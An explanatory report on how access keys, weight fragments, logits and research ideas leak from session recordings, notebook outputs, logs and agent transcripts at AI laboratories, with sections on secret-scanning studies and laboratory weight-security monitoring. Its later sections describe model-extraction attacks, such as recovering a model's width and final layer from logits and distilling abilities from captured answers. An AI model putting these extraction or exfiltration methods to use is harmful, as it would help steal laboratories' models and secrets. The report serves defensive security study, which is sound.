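# Leaks of secrets and model artifacts through recorded research sessions

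## What a recorded research session contains and who can reach it

A session recording is a stored copy of what a person or an artificial intelligence (AI) agent did and saw while working on a computer. It may be text, a list of events, a series of images or a video. AI laboratories make some of these recordings on purpose, to check who has handled their models. Others are a by-product of ordinary tools that save their output so that nobody has to run the work twice. Both kinds can contain passwords, pieces of a model, answers from an unreleased model, and research ideas. An outsider who obtains a recording gets whatever it contains, even if the laboratory guarded the originals well.

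Few public cases involve a recorder that a laboratory built to monitor access to its models. Most of the evidence comes from related systems, such as shared notebooks, support tools and log databases, and only partly applies to model access.

### One session and its copies

In an invented example, a researcher works in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its output (Jupyter is the usual format). The notebook runs on one of the laboratory's servers, to which the laboratory has added a logger. The logger copies all the code she runs and the text it returns to a log store, a database that collects records from programs and recorders. A plain Jupyter server would log much less, mostly file names, times and errors. A second recorder films her screen.

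At 10:00 a researcher opens the notebook. The log records her account name, the time and the file name, "long-context-fix". A rival could already learn something from that file name. At 10:04 she loads a checkpoint, a saved set of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights move from guarded storage into the server's memory. No recorder copies them, and the log records only the path to the file.

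At 10:07 the researcher prints the run's configuration to check a setting, and the output includes an access key for the storage system. She saves the notebook by hand at 10:08, then notices the key at 10:12 and clears the output. Jupyter automatically saves an open notebook every two minutes, according to a user guide from the mapping-software company Esri, so by 10:14 the notebook file no longer contains the key. But Jupyter also keeps a second copy in a hidden folder, which it updates only when the user saves by hand. The developers' note on the feature, hosted by RhodeCode, says they wanted to give users a single point to go back to. The researcher does not save by hand again that day, so the hidden copy still contains the key.

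At 10:20 a researcher working in a notebook prints 64 numbers from one corner of a weight matrix to see whether training has made any of them unusually large or small. At 10:31 she gives the laboratory's unreleased model twenty math problems, and the answers appear under her code. At 10:50 she types a paragraph explaining why a change to the order of the training data stopped the model from losing track of long documents.

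| Item | Notebook file | Hidden copy | Server log | Screen video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access key | Until about 10:14 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for five minutes |
| Corner of the weight matrix | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answers from the unreleased model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Note on the training change | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The note does not appear in the server log because it is text, not code that someone runs. At noon, though, the laboratory's search index, which helps staff find old experiments, takes in both the notebook file and the log. At night the backup copies everything, including the hidden folder. Although she deleted the only copy she knew about, by morning the key that she saw for five minutes is in the hidden copy, the log, the video, the search index and the backup.

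### What each kind of recorder picks up

A notebook stores its code's output alongside the code, so a person who shares the file for the code can share the output by accident. A terminal recorder saves the commands a user types and the output they produce. It usually misses passwords, because terminals do not display them as the user types. A keystroke recorder captures passwords and text that the user typed and then deleted, but it does not capture the computer's output.

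The American standards body NIST treats this sort of capture as separate from ordinary event logging. Its control on session audits, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, covers keystrokes, websites visited and file transfers. Organisations following that control switch the capture on in well-defined situations, such as when they suspect a particular person. Notebooks in normal use have no such switch and save all day for every user.

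Screen video captures anything visible, including things unrelated to the session, such as a pop-up message from a colleague. Commercial products often combine video with text. The identity-management company Okta sells a gateway that, according to its documentation page *Session recording*, records both text (SSH) and graphical (Remote Desktop) connections to servers for audit, training or server monitoring. Okta offers it for servers in general, not for model weights in particular. But a researcher could connect to a training machine over SSH through such a gateway, so it is fairly similar to the recorder a laboratory would want.

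Job logs record what happens while nobody is at the keyboard. A scheduler starts a long training run and stores what the program prints: the launch command, the settings, the error rate at each step, and a dump of the program's state if it crashes. Several months of these logs come close to a laboratory diary, including the failed attempts, and a competitor might pay a good deal to avoid repeating those failures.

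An AI agent's transcript contains its instructions, the commands it ran and the results. When an agent reads a file, the file's text enters the conversation, so the transcript usually contains that text and not just a record that the agent opened the file. An agent asked to find out why a run failed may, within a minute, read the configuration with the key, the job log and the researcher's note, then write a clear summary of all three. The transcript probably holds more information in a single file than any of the other recordings.

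### Why the copy is often easier to reach

A secondary leak path is a route by which protected information escapes from a copy rather than from the system that guards the original. In its report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) points out that a thief can take the weights from a less protected copy even if the laboratory has comprehensive security everywhere else. The same applies to a key or a paragraph of text, which are far easier to copy by accident than weights.

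RAND describes five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states. At SL3, it would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with a cap on output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Log stores rarely have such limits. In the invented laboratory, every engineer can search the log store, because any of them may be on call when a server fails. The security analysts, the people who run the backups and perhaps an outside vendor's support staff can read it too. Nobody decided to show these people the unreleased model's answers, but they can read them because they have access to the logging tool.

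The weights and the logs also have different administrators. The team that looks after the weights knows how valuable they are, but the team that runs the log store sees the logs as a storage expense. Okta's recorder first saves its files on the gateway, where they either stay or move to cloud storage that the customer chooses and sets up. Okta signs each file so that an intruder cannot alter it to hide what they did, but leaves encryption to the customer. The file names include the time, team and user, so anyone who can list the folder can see who was working and when.

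RAND's early security levels take a similar approach. At SL2, the records go into a store that accepts new entries but allows no edits. Both designs address an intruder who wants to erase his tracks, but a signature does not stop a thief who only wants to read the recording.

The problem gets worse over time because a laboratory may delete a checkpoint once a better one exists, but it keeps recordings so that someone can look back at them.

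Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time, or a conspicuous amount of traffic, to get them out. The limit is a sensible defence for the weights, but it offers very little protection for a forty-character access key. Where the log store is outside the protected systems, the recorder itself is permitted to send such secrets out, and does so throughout the day.

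The recorded copy is not always the weak point. A log store with three readers and a competent security team can be harder to get into than a research server with two hundred users. The copy is also usually incomplete. Sixty-four numbers are not a model, and how much larger printed samples reveal depends on what they contain. But the laboratory cannot assume that the content kept its original protection when it was copied.

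### What a laboratory can take back

If someone steals the recording of the invented session, the access key is the easiest loss to recover from, though possibly the most dangerous one for the first few hours. It is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that grants access to whoever holds it, and the laboratory can cancel it and issue another. But somebody has to notice the theft first, and cancelling the key does not undo what the thief has already done. If the key opens the folder of checkpoints, the thief can use that one leaked line to copy the whole model.

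Someone who steals a model's complete weights can immediately run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot revoke or disable that copy.

A model's outputs can also be sensitive, though they look more harmless because models exist to produce them for people. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending laboratories against state attackers, counts outputs among the critical assets because a rival could use them for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) or to work out how the model operates. A year of agent transcripts from an unreleased model might get a rival far, while twenty of its answers to mathematics problems would not.

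The remaining item, the paragraph from 10:50, is an algorithmic insight, meaning knowledge about a model's design or training that a competitor could reuse without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the theft of weights and insights by what the thief gains. Stolen weights provide one model that works immediately, while a stolen insight has no immediate use but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the core of this method before publication would have had no model to run, but would have gained a lasting advantage in making models useful.

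The stakes are large because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give. They also warn that insights can leak through something as minor as a screen visible to an outsider, and that the risk grows with the number of employees who work with an insight. Each person who can replay the screen video adds to that risk.

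A stolen training recipe is of little use without the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief could sell it to someone who has them. A laboratory cannot take back a leaked idea, but the leak matters less once other laboratories find the same idea or a better one, sometimes within weeks.

### Why laboratories record at all

Some employees have to work with the weights. If a laboratory avoids these risks by recording nothing, it cannot tell afterwards which employee, or which intruder using an employee's account, took a copy.

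RAND's 2024 scheme includes recording from its lowest level, SL1, where a log shows which account opened the weights and when. At SL2, the laboratory records every sensitive interaction for review, including interactions with code that can reach the weights as well as with the weights themselves. SL3 is the first level that aims to stop insiders. Security staff watch samples of the activity, and the laboratory tells employees about the monitoring to deter misuse. RAND adds hardware protection for the monitoring logs only at SL4, which is late if the logs contain information worth stealing.

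Laboratories and standards bodies have since taken up much of this. Anthropic's 2025 measures include central logging of security events with automated analysis, and monitoring of access to the weights. Employees who need that access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example safety framework in which a hypothetical developer limits unmonitored internal access to weights. According to a summary by the security association ASIS International, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires an internal registry of every device and location that stores a model's parameters. A laboratory that interpreted this literally would have to decide whether to register a log store that contains printed weights.

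The 2026 draft from Thiergart and colleagues goes furthest. Its monitoring increases with the sensitivity of a person's job, from occasional account audits to intensive monitoring of how the most trusted staff use restricted systems. This is a reasonable defence against insiders, but it also means the most detailed recordings would come from the people who see the most valuable material.

The same draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves that hold the weights, where only tested and signed code may run. Under that rule our researcher could not have printed her matrix at 10:20. She could still have questioned the model and written her note on the wider internal network, where the draft allows quick experiments, so the recording would still contain the model's answers and her idea, but not the weights. The draft's main use case is a laboratory close to automating its own research, where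 an AI agent may well write the 10:50 note. The agent's transcript would then contain the note and every step that led to it.

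## Secrets saved in the output of public notebooks

The access key in the invented session reached the notebook file because Jupyter saved what the code printed. This also happens in published notebooks, where security researchers can search for keys and count them. Public notebooks have the same file format as private ones, so they are good evidence of what a notebook captures, although they are very different from a recorder that a laboratory built to monitor access to its weights.

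### How a key gets into a file with clean code

A notebook is a text file in JSON, a format that gives each piece of data a name. The official documentation, Jupyter's *The Notebook file format*, describes the file as a list of cells. Each code cell has a "source" field for the code and an "outputs" field for what the code returned. The made-up cell below reads a storage key from the environment, a set of values that the operating system passes to a program. Security guides recommend this because it keeps the key out of the code.

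```json
{
  "cell_type": "code",
  "execution_count": 7,
  "metadata": {},
  "source": [
    "config = {'region': 'eu-1', 'key': os.environ['STORE_KEY']}\n",
    "config"
  ],
  "outputs": [
    {
      "output_type": "execute_result",
      "execution_count": 7,
      "metadata": {},
      "data": {
        "text/plain": "{'region': 'eu-1', 'key': 'made-up-4f9c21'}"
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The code contains only the key's name, STORE_KEY. The key itself is in the output, because the last line of the code is just "config" and Jupyter automatically displays the value of a cell's last line. Anyone with the file can read the key, but a colleague who reviewed only the code would miss the leak.

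Jupyter saves printed text and error messages in the same "outputs" field. For errors, it also saves the traceback, a list of the steps that led to the failure. Collapsing a long output only changes how it is displayed, and the text stays in the file.

### Wiz's search for working keys

Much of the evidence on keys in notebooks comes from *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, Wiz's report on its month-long search of public code. Wiz is a cloud-security company that sells a secrets scanner, so it has a commercial interest in finding a large problem. It scanned thousands of repositories (project folders with their full history) and found hundreds of secrets. Wiz counted only secrets it had validated, to exclude placeholders and test strings. Many still worked when it published the report.

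Wiz did not publish its full method for choosing repositories, but it said that following recent development activity worked much better than picking popular projects. In a conference talk with the same title, Wiz researcher Shay Berkovich (2025) named the tools: a public archive of activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, GitHub's query interface and automated scanners. Because the talk was about finding targets likely to have valuable secrets, Wiz's results cannot give a leak rate for GitHub as a whole.

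Notebooks contained more secrets than any other file type, and Wiz calls them "by far the most leak-prone". But Wiz shows their share only in a chart, with no percentage in the text, and does not say how many notebooks it scanned. A notebook may be riskier than an ordinary Python file, or the sample may have contained a lot of notebooks. The write-up is also inconsistent about how many of the five most common types of secret were AI-related, giving four in its summary and three in its main text. Either number is high for a search that did not target AI projects.

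The most common keys in notebooks were for Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets; Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's paid service for running OpenAI's models; and Weights & Biases, which stores records of training runs. A stolen Weights & Biases key could give access to a company's job logs.

Wiz estimates that about 40% of the secrets could have a real impact on companies. It reported one to Microsoft that could have exposed sensitive personnel data. Of the secrets that affected companies, 56% were in employees' personal repositories, which their employers might never scan.

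Wiz's follow-up, the *Exposure Report*, gives the clearest account of what AI companies' keys can give access to. It covers the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list. Of those with a presence on GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one verified secret. At one company, which Wiz does not name, a Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees' keys at the same company exposed the training data of many private models through Weights & Biases. Wiz does not say whether these keys were in notebooks. It found the token in a deleted fork (a copy of a repository under another account) and reports no theft.

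Some keys belonging to LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, turned up in notebooks, as well as in Python and settings files. They were for LangSmith, the company's observability platform, which records what an AI application does as it runs. Several had organisation-wide permissions. Of the leaks in the Wiz work, this one is the most similar to a leak from a laboratory's session recorder, because the saved keys could give access to a second store of recordings. LangChain fixed the leak promptly.

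### Four ways to save a secret by accident

Some people in Wiz's sample had typed a key directly into the code or a comment. The other leaks came through output, often from people who had handled the key properly until then.

The simplest way to leak a secret is to print the variable that holds it, which people do to check that the value has loaded. In a notebook, typing the variable's name is enough to display it. The leak is easier to overlook when someone prints a whole configuration, because the key is one line among many harmless settings. In one of Wiz's examples, a developer loaded an Azure OpenAI key from the environment, as the guides advise, and then printed the loaded configuration.

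Leaks from diagnostic functions are harder to guard against. Wiz shows calls to functions named show() and list() that printed API keys (which let a program use an online service) along with other details. Users can't tell from these names that the functions will display a key, and they may have called them for some other information.

Error messages mostly expose information other than secrets, such as folder names, network details and the setup of the developer's machine. Wiz considers these details useful to an attacker who can connect them to the developer's employer. At an AI laboratory, a failed attempt to load a checkpoint could leave the full path to the weights in the notebook's saved output, though not the weights themselves.

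Even people who write security guides make this mistake. A guest post on the blog of GitGuardian, another company that sells secret scanning, recommends fetching keys from a secret manager, a service that stores them and supplies them on request. The last line of its sample code prints the fetched secret, so anyone who ran the code in Jupyter and saved the notebook would save the secret in it too. The post nevertheless tells readers that their notebooks "contain no secret".

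AI agents can also leak secrets through printed output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a task, and found that 520 leaked credentials. Of the 1,371 issues caused by developers' carelessness rather than malice, 73.5% were print or logging commands. Agent frameworks feed printed output into the model's conversation, so a key that might otherwise appear only on the developer's screen also ends up in the agent's transcript if the operator keeps one.

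### A bug study that found no security issues in notebooks

In *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025) studied far more material than a quick search would cover and "didn't find any security issues in Notebook documents". This only appears to contradict Wiz's findings, because the researchers were looking for something else.

The study covered 376 active and relevant repositories, chosen from the 1,000 most popular public notebook repositories on GitHub. It compared two versions of a notebook by joining the Python code cells in each and comparing the structure of the code. This method leaves out saved output, so if a developer had printed a key and later cleared the output without changing the code, the comparison would show no change.

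The team then read 230 bugs by hand and sorted them by cause, such as wrong file paths or misused libraries. A printed key would not count as a bug here, because the code still works. They looked for security problems in a separate set of 156 repositories, which hold the software that runs notebooks, and found 62 relevant fixes, mostly for weaknesses in web security and access control. They did not search notebook output for strings that look like keys, or test whether any worked.

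They reasonably ignored output, which makes versions hard to compare. In one example, a developer corrected a single line of code, and the file also changed in a long block of numbers saved from an earlier run. Those numbers are irrelevant to a study of bugs, but a laboratory worried about leaks would want to know what they were. So the study provides good evidence about faults in notebook code but almost none about exposed secrets.

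### From the 2019 study to the 2026 figures

Keys were leaking through public code long before the current AI boom. For *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) monitored new files on GitHub for almost six months and searched a snapshot of 13% of its open-source repositories. They found leaks in more than 100,000 repositories and thousands of new secrets every day, most of which stayed available for weeks or longer. These figures are an undercount. The researchers deliberately searched only for keys with a distinctive format, which ruled out passwords, and GitHub's search skipped files over 384 kilobytes, a size that a notebook with a few charts can easily exceed.

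*Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 survey of 109 developers, 30.3% of whom had encountered a leak of secrets in code. The sample was small and partly self-selected. The researchers invited 5,310 GitHub users, who made up 59 of the 109 participants. The paper also describes a case at Toyota, where someone published a key in 2017 that put the accounts of 296,019 customers at risk, and the company took more than five years to cancel it.

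The largest count is currently in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. The company detected 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) during 2025. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81% more than in 2024. Leaked keys for Weights & Biases rose by 114%.

GitGuardian reports an overall rise of 34%, but that figure depends on which total is used for 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle keys, cites GitGuardian's earlier 2024 total of 23.8 million, which would make the rise only about 21%. GitGuardian's page for the new report now gives about 21 million for 2024, perhaps because the company changed how it counts. The paper calls the earlier total "a vendor measurement, not a census" and notes that detecting a key does not prove that it worked or that anyone used it. The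 same caution applies to the new total, which also covers all kinds of files, not just notebooks.

None of these researchers measured how often laboratories' private recordings leak. A key in a public notebook leaks as soon as the owner publishes the file, but a private recording leaks only if someone breaks in, shares it by mistake or misuses their access. Public files cannot show how often that happens. They may also contain fewer secrets than private ones, since some people clean a file before publishing it. GitGuardian reports that internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets written into the code. That suggests people take less care when they expect only colleagues to read their work, though this figure also comes from a vendor and covers secrets stored in repositories, not secrets leaked from them.

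### How well the usual remedies work

Clearing a notebook's output removes any secrets saved there, and Jupyter has a menu command for it. Researchers may forget to use the command, so many teams automate it. A free tool called nbstripout can remove the output whenever someone commits a notebook to Git, the version-control system behind GitHub. This protects against the leaks in Wiz's examples that came through output, provided that everyone has installed it. Git does not set up nbstripout's filter when someone copies a repository, because doing so could run unknown code on that person's machine. A new employee who hasn't installed the tool can therefore commit a notebook with its output intact.

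The tool's developers also offer an automatic check on GitHub that rejects notebooks with output before a team merges them into the main project. The check runs after the author has uploaded the file, so if the repository is public, any secret in the output is already exposed. Some of the tool's settings also weaken the protection. One keeps any output below a chosen size so that a team can drop large images and keep short results, which can include a forty-character key.

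The larger objection to clearing output is that researchers often want to keep it. A notebook without its charts and error rates is much less useful to a colleague, and someone may have to repeat an expensive run to recover them. A team that clears everything will probably store its results somewhere else and have to protect them there too.

Scanning a notebook for secrets before each commit lets people keep harmless output. The scanner searches for strings that look like keys and blocks the commit if it finds one. Most scanners recognise keys by their format, so they miss keys whose formats they don't yet cover. Wiz found that one or more popular scanners missed keys for Weights & Biases, Perplexity, Groq and NVIDIA, which are all common in AI work. GitGuardian counted 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025 and blames GitHub's delay in extending its protection to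 new providers. Both companies sell scanners, but the weakness is real and affects their own products too. Wiz also advises teams to check that their scanner doesn't skip very large notebooks.

A scanner that finds every key would still miss the corner of the weight matrix and the note about the order of the training data, because neither has a format that marks it as secret. Automatic masking of secrets in recordings has the same problem.

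Short-lived keys limit the damage after a leak. If the storage key in the invented session had expired after an hour, the copy in that night's backup would have been useless. Few organisations seem to set such short lifetimes. When GitGuardian retested keys that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Short lifetimes do not help against a thief who reads the output before the key expires. They also take some engineering, because a training run that lasts for weeks has to renew its keys without stopping.

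A laboratory should probably start with short-lived keys, the only one of these measures that still works when nobody notices the leak. Scanning notebooks and clearing their output then reduce the number of leaks.

### Why old copies survive a cleaned notebook

Suppose a researcher commits a notebook with a key in its output, notices the mistake the next day, clears the output and commits again. The current file no longer contains the key, but Git keeps every committed version, including the previous day's. Meli and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a new commit cannot fix the leak, because anyone with the repository can recover the secret from its history.

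The researcher can rewrite the history with a script from nbstripout's developers that strips the output from every old version of a notebook, though they warn users to run it carefully. The script changes only the copy on which someone runs it, so colleagues who downloaded the repository earlier and the owners of any forks still have the old versions. Chen and colleagues found that secrets which developers had removed from 107 repositories remained in more than 50 independent forks.

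Automatic clearing can also leave the key on the researcher's own machine. In its normal mode, nbstripout removes the output only from the version that Git receives, so the researcher keeps the results in the file on disk. In the invented laboratory, the search index and the nightly backup would therefore still copy the key.

Secrets are harder to remove from a separate session recording. In the invented laboratory, the server log and the screen video would both still contain the key. Neither recorder checks for later changes to the notebook, and Git tools have no connection to the log store or the video files. Someone would have to find and remove the key in both the log and the video.

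For this reason, the laboratory should cancel an exposed key first and clean up afterwards. It can't cancel the matrix numbers or the unreleased model's answers, so it would have to track down every copy of them.

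## How much printed weights, logits and model outputs reveal

The researcher in the invented session printed 64 numbers from the corner of a weight matrix, too few for anyone to build a model from. If the matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models with about 7 billion weights, it holds 16,777,216 numbers, and the recordings would contain one in every 262,144 of them.

### How little of a model fits in a printout

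If she had typed only the matrix's name, the notebook would have saved even less. Many laboratories build and train models in the software library PyTorch. By default, according to its *torch.set_printoptions* documentation, PyTorch prints numbers to four decimal places and, for anything with more than 1,000 numbers, shows only the first three and last three along each dimension. For a matrix, that leaves six rows of six numbers, or 36 values.

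Somebody has to change that setting to print the whole matrix. Each number then takes about nine characters, counting the sign, comma and space, so the matrix fills roughly 151 megabytes of text. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 63 gigabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for an ordinary file that uses two bytes per weight. Capturing those weights on screen video is even less practical, because a screen with 50 lines of eight numbers would have to fill 17.5 million times, which takes more than six months at one screen per second. This volume is what protects the weights. Rounding to four decimals adds little protection, because companies routinely run models whose weights they have rounded to 8 bits or fewer.

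If a rival released a model with the same 36 values in the same places, the laboratory would have strong evidence that the rival had copied at least that matrix, because a coincidence is practically impossible. But the 36 values reveal almost nothing about the other 16.8 million, so they would barely help someone rebuild the matrix.

### Small items that a recording can hold whole

If a researcher types the name of the whole model, PyTorch displays an outline of its layers and their dimensions, usually a few dozen lines long, with no weights. The outline shows the model's width (how many numbers represent its internal state at each step), how many layers it has and how large its vocabulary is. A competitor could not run the model from this, but would know much of its design.

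Some research products are small enough to leak completely. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to push its behaviour in some direction, and a probe is a small classifier that detects a property in that state. For a model of width 4,096, a steering vector or simple probe has about 4,096 numbers and takes 37 kilobytes to print in full. By default, PyTorch prints only six of them. But it prints lists of 1,000 numbers or fewer in full, so a probe for a small research model such as GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appears whole. Either item works only with the model it was made for, so a thief also needs that model, which is easy to get if it is public.

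Training settings take even less space. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) gives the main settings for its training runs on a single line: three passes through the data, a learning rate of 0.00001, a warm-up over the first tenth of the run and a limit of 16,384 tokens per example. Those values are ordinary, but a frontier laboratory may have needed months of failed runs to find its own, and they would also fit on one line of a job log.

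A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. It is already plain text, and an agent's transcript often begins with it.

| Item | Size as text | What a default printout contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 7 billion weights | 63 gigabytes | Its outline, but no weights |
| 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 151 megabytes | 36 of 16,777,216 numbers |
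| Steering vector, width 4,096 | 37 kilobytes | 6 of 4,096 numbers |
| Probe, width 768 | 7 kilobytes | All of it |
| System prompt | Often a few kilobytes | All of it |
| Main training settings | Under 1 kilobyte | All of them |

### Why saved logits reveal a model's width

A language model writes one token at a time (a token here is a word or part of a word, not an access token). Before writing each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers save logits to compare models or to train a smaller model on them, and many commercial services return the logarithms of the probabilities, called logprobs.

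To calculate the logits, the model first condenses the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. It then multiplies that vector by a fixed matrix, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, W turns a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits. The logits cannot vary independently, because those 4,096 numbers determine all of them.

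A toy model with five tokens and a width of two shows the consequence. Prompt A produces the hidden vector (1, 2), so the score for "ran" is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Prompts B and C produce (3, 1) and (−1, 3), respectively.

| Token | Row of W | Logits for A | Logits for B | Logits for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| the | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| ran | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
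| sat | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Someone who steals the saved logits sees only the last three columns. Column C equals twice column A minus column B, and any further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The thief can conclude that the width is two. Columns A and B also give the thief W with its columns mixed by an unknown two-by-two matrix.

The same reasoning works at any size. If the logits from n prompts are the columns of a matrix Q, and the corresponding hidden vectors are the columns of a matrix H, then Q = WH. If the width is d, W has only d columns, so the rank of Q (the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a mixture of the others) cannot exceed d. With enough varied prompts, it equals d. Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. Researchers therefore calculate Q's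 singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and estimate d by counting the values before a sudden drop.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) estimated the widths of six open models from their logits. For Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, they needed slightly more than 2,048 sets of logits. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of the models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

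A recording could accidentally hold enough logits for this. The model produces a full set of logits for every token it writes, so nine answers of 500 tokens each would be enough for a width of 4,096. The more likely source is a results file that an evaluation script writes and a backup then copies. Notebook printouts are an unlikely source because PyTorch shows only six of LLaMA's 32,000 logits by default. Logs that keep only the highest logits probably reveal much less, because each list covers different tokens.

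The thief may not need the mathematics at all. If the same recording contains the model's outline, the width is there in plain text.

### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues also tested five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. This was harder because OpenAI's API, the interface customers' programs use to access its models, returned only the highest logprobs for each prompt, so the team had to reconstruct the full lists from up to tens of millions of queries. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

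| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team could recover the final layer, the matrix W, only in the mixed form shown in the toy example. It copied this layer for ada and babbage, then deleted the data. It did not copy the layer for the other three models, to protect their weights. At OpenAI's request, it did not publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently found the same weakness and published their own estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width, about 4,096.

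These results reveal the width of each model and recover one small layer, W, from two of them. In LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million numbers, less than 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more layers, because the rest of the model is not a simple multiplication. They also found no immediate practical use for W, although knowing the width helps a competitor guess a model's total size.

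The tested models are now old. After the team warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs, which made the attack impossible or more expensive. The protection was incomplete, at least at OpenAI, where API users could still work out the logprob of any token, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025). API restrictions also don't protect a laboratory's own files, which may contain complete logits.

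That 2025 paper's main result is that a single complete set of logprobs can identify the model that produced it. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length before multiplying it by W, so every possible vector lies on a sphere. The multiplication stretches this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape differs between models. When Finlayson and colleagues checked outputs from four open models, each set was closest to its own model's ellipse by several orders of magnitude. The method could also distinguish the final version of one model, Olmo 2, from the checkpoint just before it.

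A laboratory could use the ellipse to prove which of its models a leaked file came from. An outsider would find this much harder, because the check requires the ellipse's exact shape. That shape has been recovered from the outputs of a tiny model with a width of 64. The work grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model of width 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long.

Other recent work tries to learn more than the width. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that logits collected across many prompts and replies also have a simple, low-rank structure. They could generate a reply to one prompt by combining the model's logits on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. A formal follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), shows that an algorithm can in theory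 learn a model with this structure efficiently. Of these results, this is the closest to rebuilding a model from logits. But the algorithm has to choose its own queries, and a stolen recording contains only the queries staff happened to make. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, recovered part of the structure of inner layers in small image models, but they needed each layer's raw output for inputs of their choice.

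Saved scores can also reveal what someone asked the model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) studies how to recover a hidden prompt from the logprobs of the reply. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple showed three models pictures of simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether there was a blue sphere. The scores for "yes" and "no" mostly revealed things that affected the answer, such as blur in the picture. With more of the top scores, simple probes could also identify the sphere's size and material, which neither the question nor the answer mentioned. A laboratory that deletes confidential inputs but keeps the scores may therefore still be storing some of the information it meant to delete.

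### Training another model on captured answers

A model's ordinary answers can be more useful than its logits for copying an ability, even though logits look more sensitive because they come from closer to the model's internals. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, using a small Qwen3 model. They trained it on school mathematics until its score on GSM8K, a set of word problems, rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. Then they tried to transfer that improvement to a fresh copy of the original model through distillation.

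The copy gained 12% of the improvement from only the highest scores for each token. It gained 56% from complete logits, even though it had learned to match the trained model's probabilities almost perfectly, and 96% from the trained model's written solutions. The logits covered text that the researchers supplied, while the written solutions showed the model working through problems step by step.

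The test used one small model and a narrow skill. The copy also had the same starting weights as the model it learned from, which a rival would not normally have. A second test, on writing code, gave a similar ranking. Training on logits gave the copy 44–46% of the improvement, while training on written answers brought it up to the trained model's level.

A rival may need surprisingly few of a model's answers to improve its own model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models answer them with its reasoning written out. They chose 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on them in 26 minutes on 16 chips. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 8 of the 30 problems to 15, and to 17 when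 the researchers also controlled how long it reasoned. Current models score far higher.

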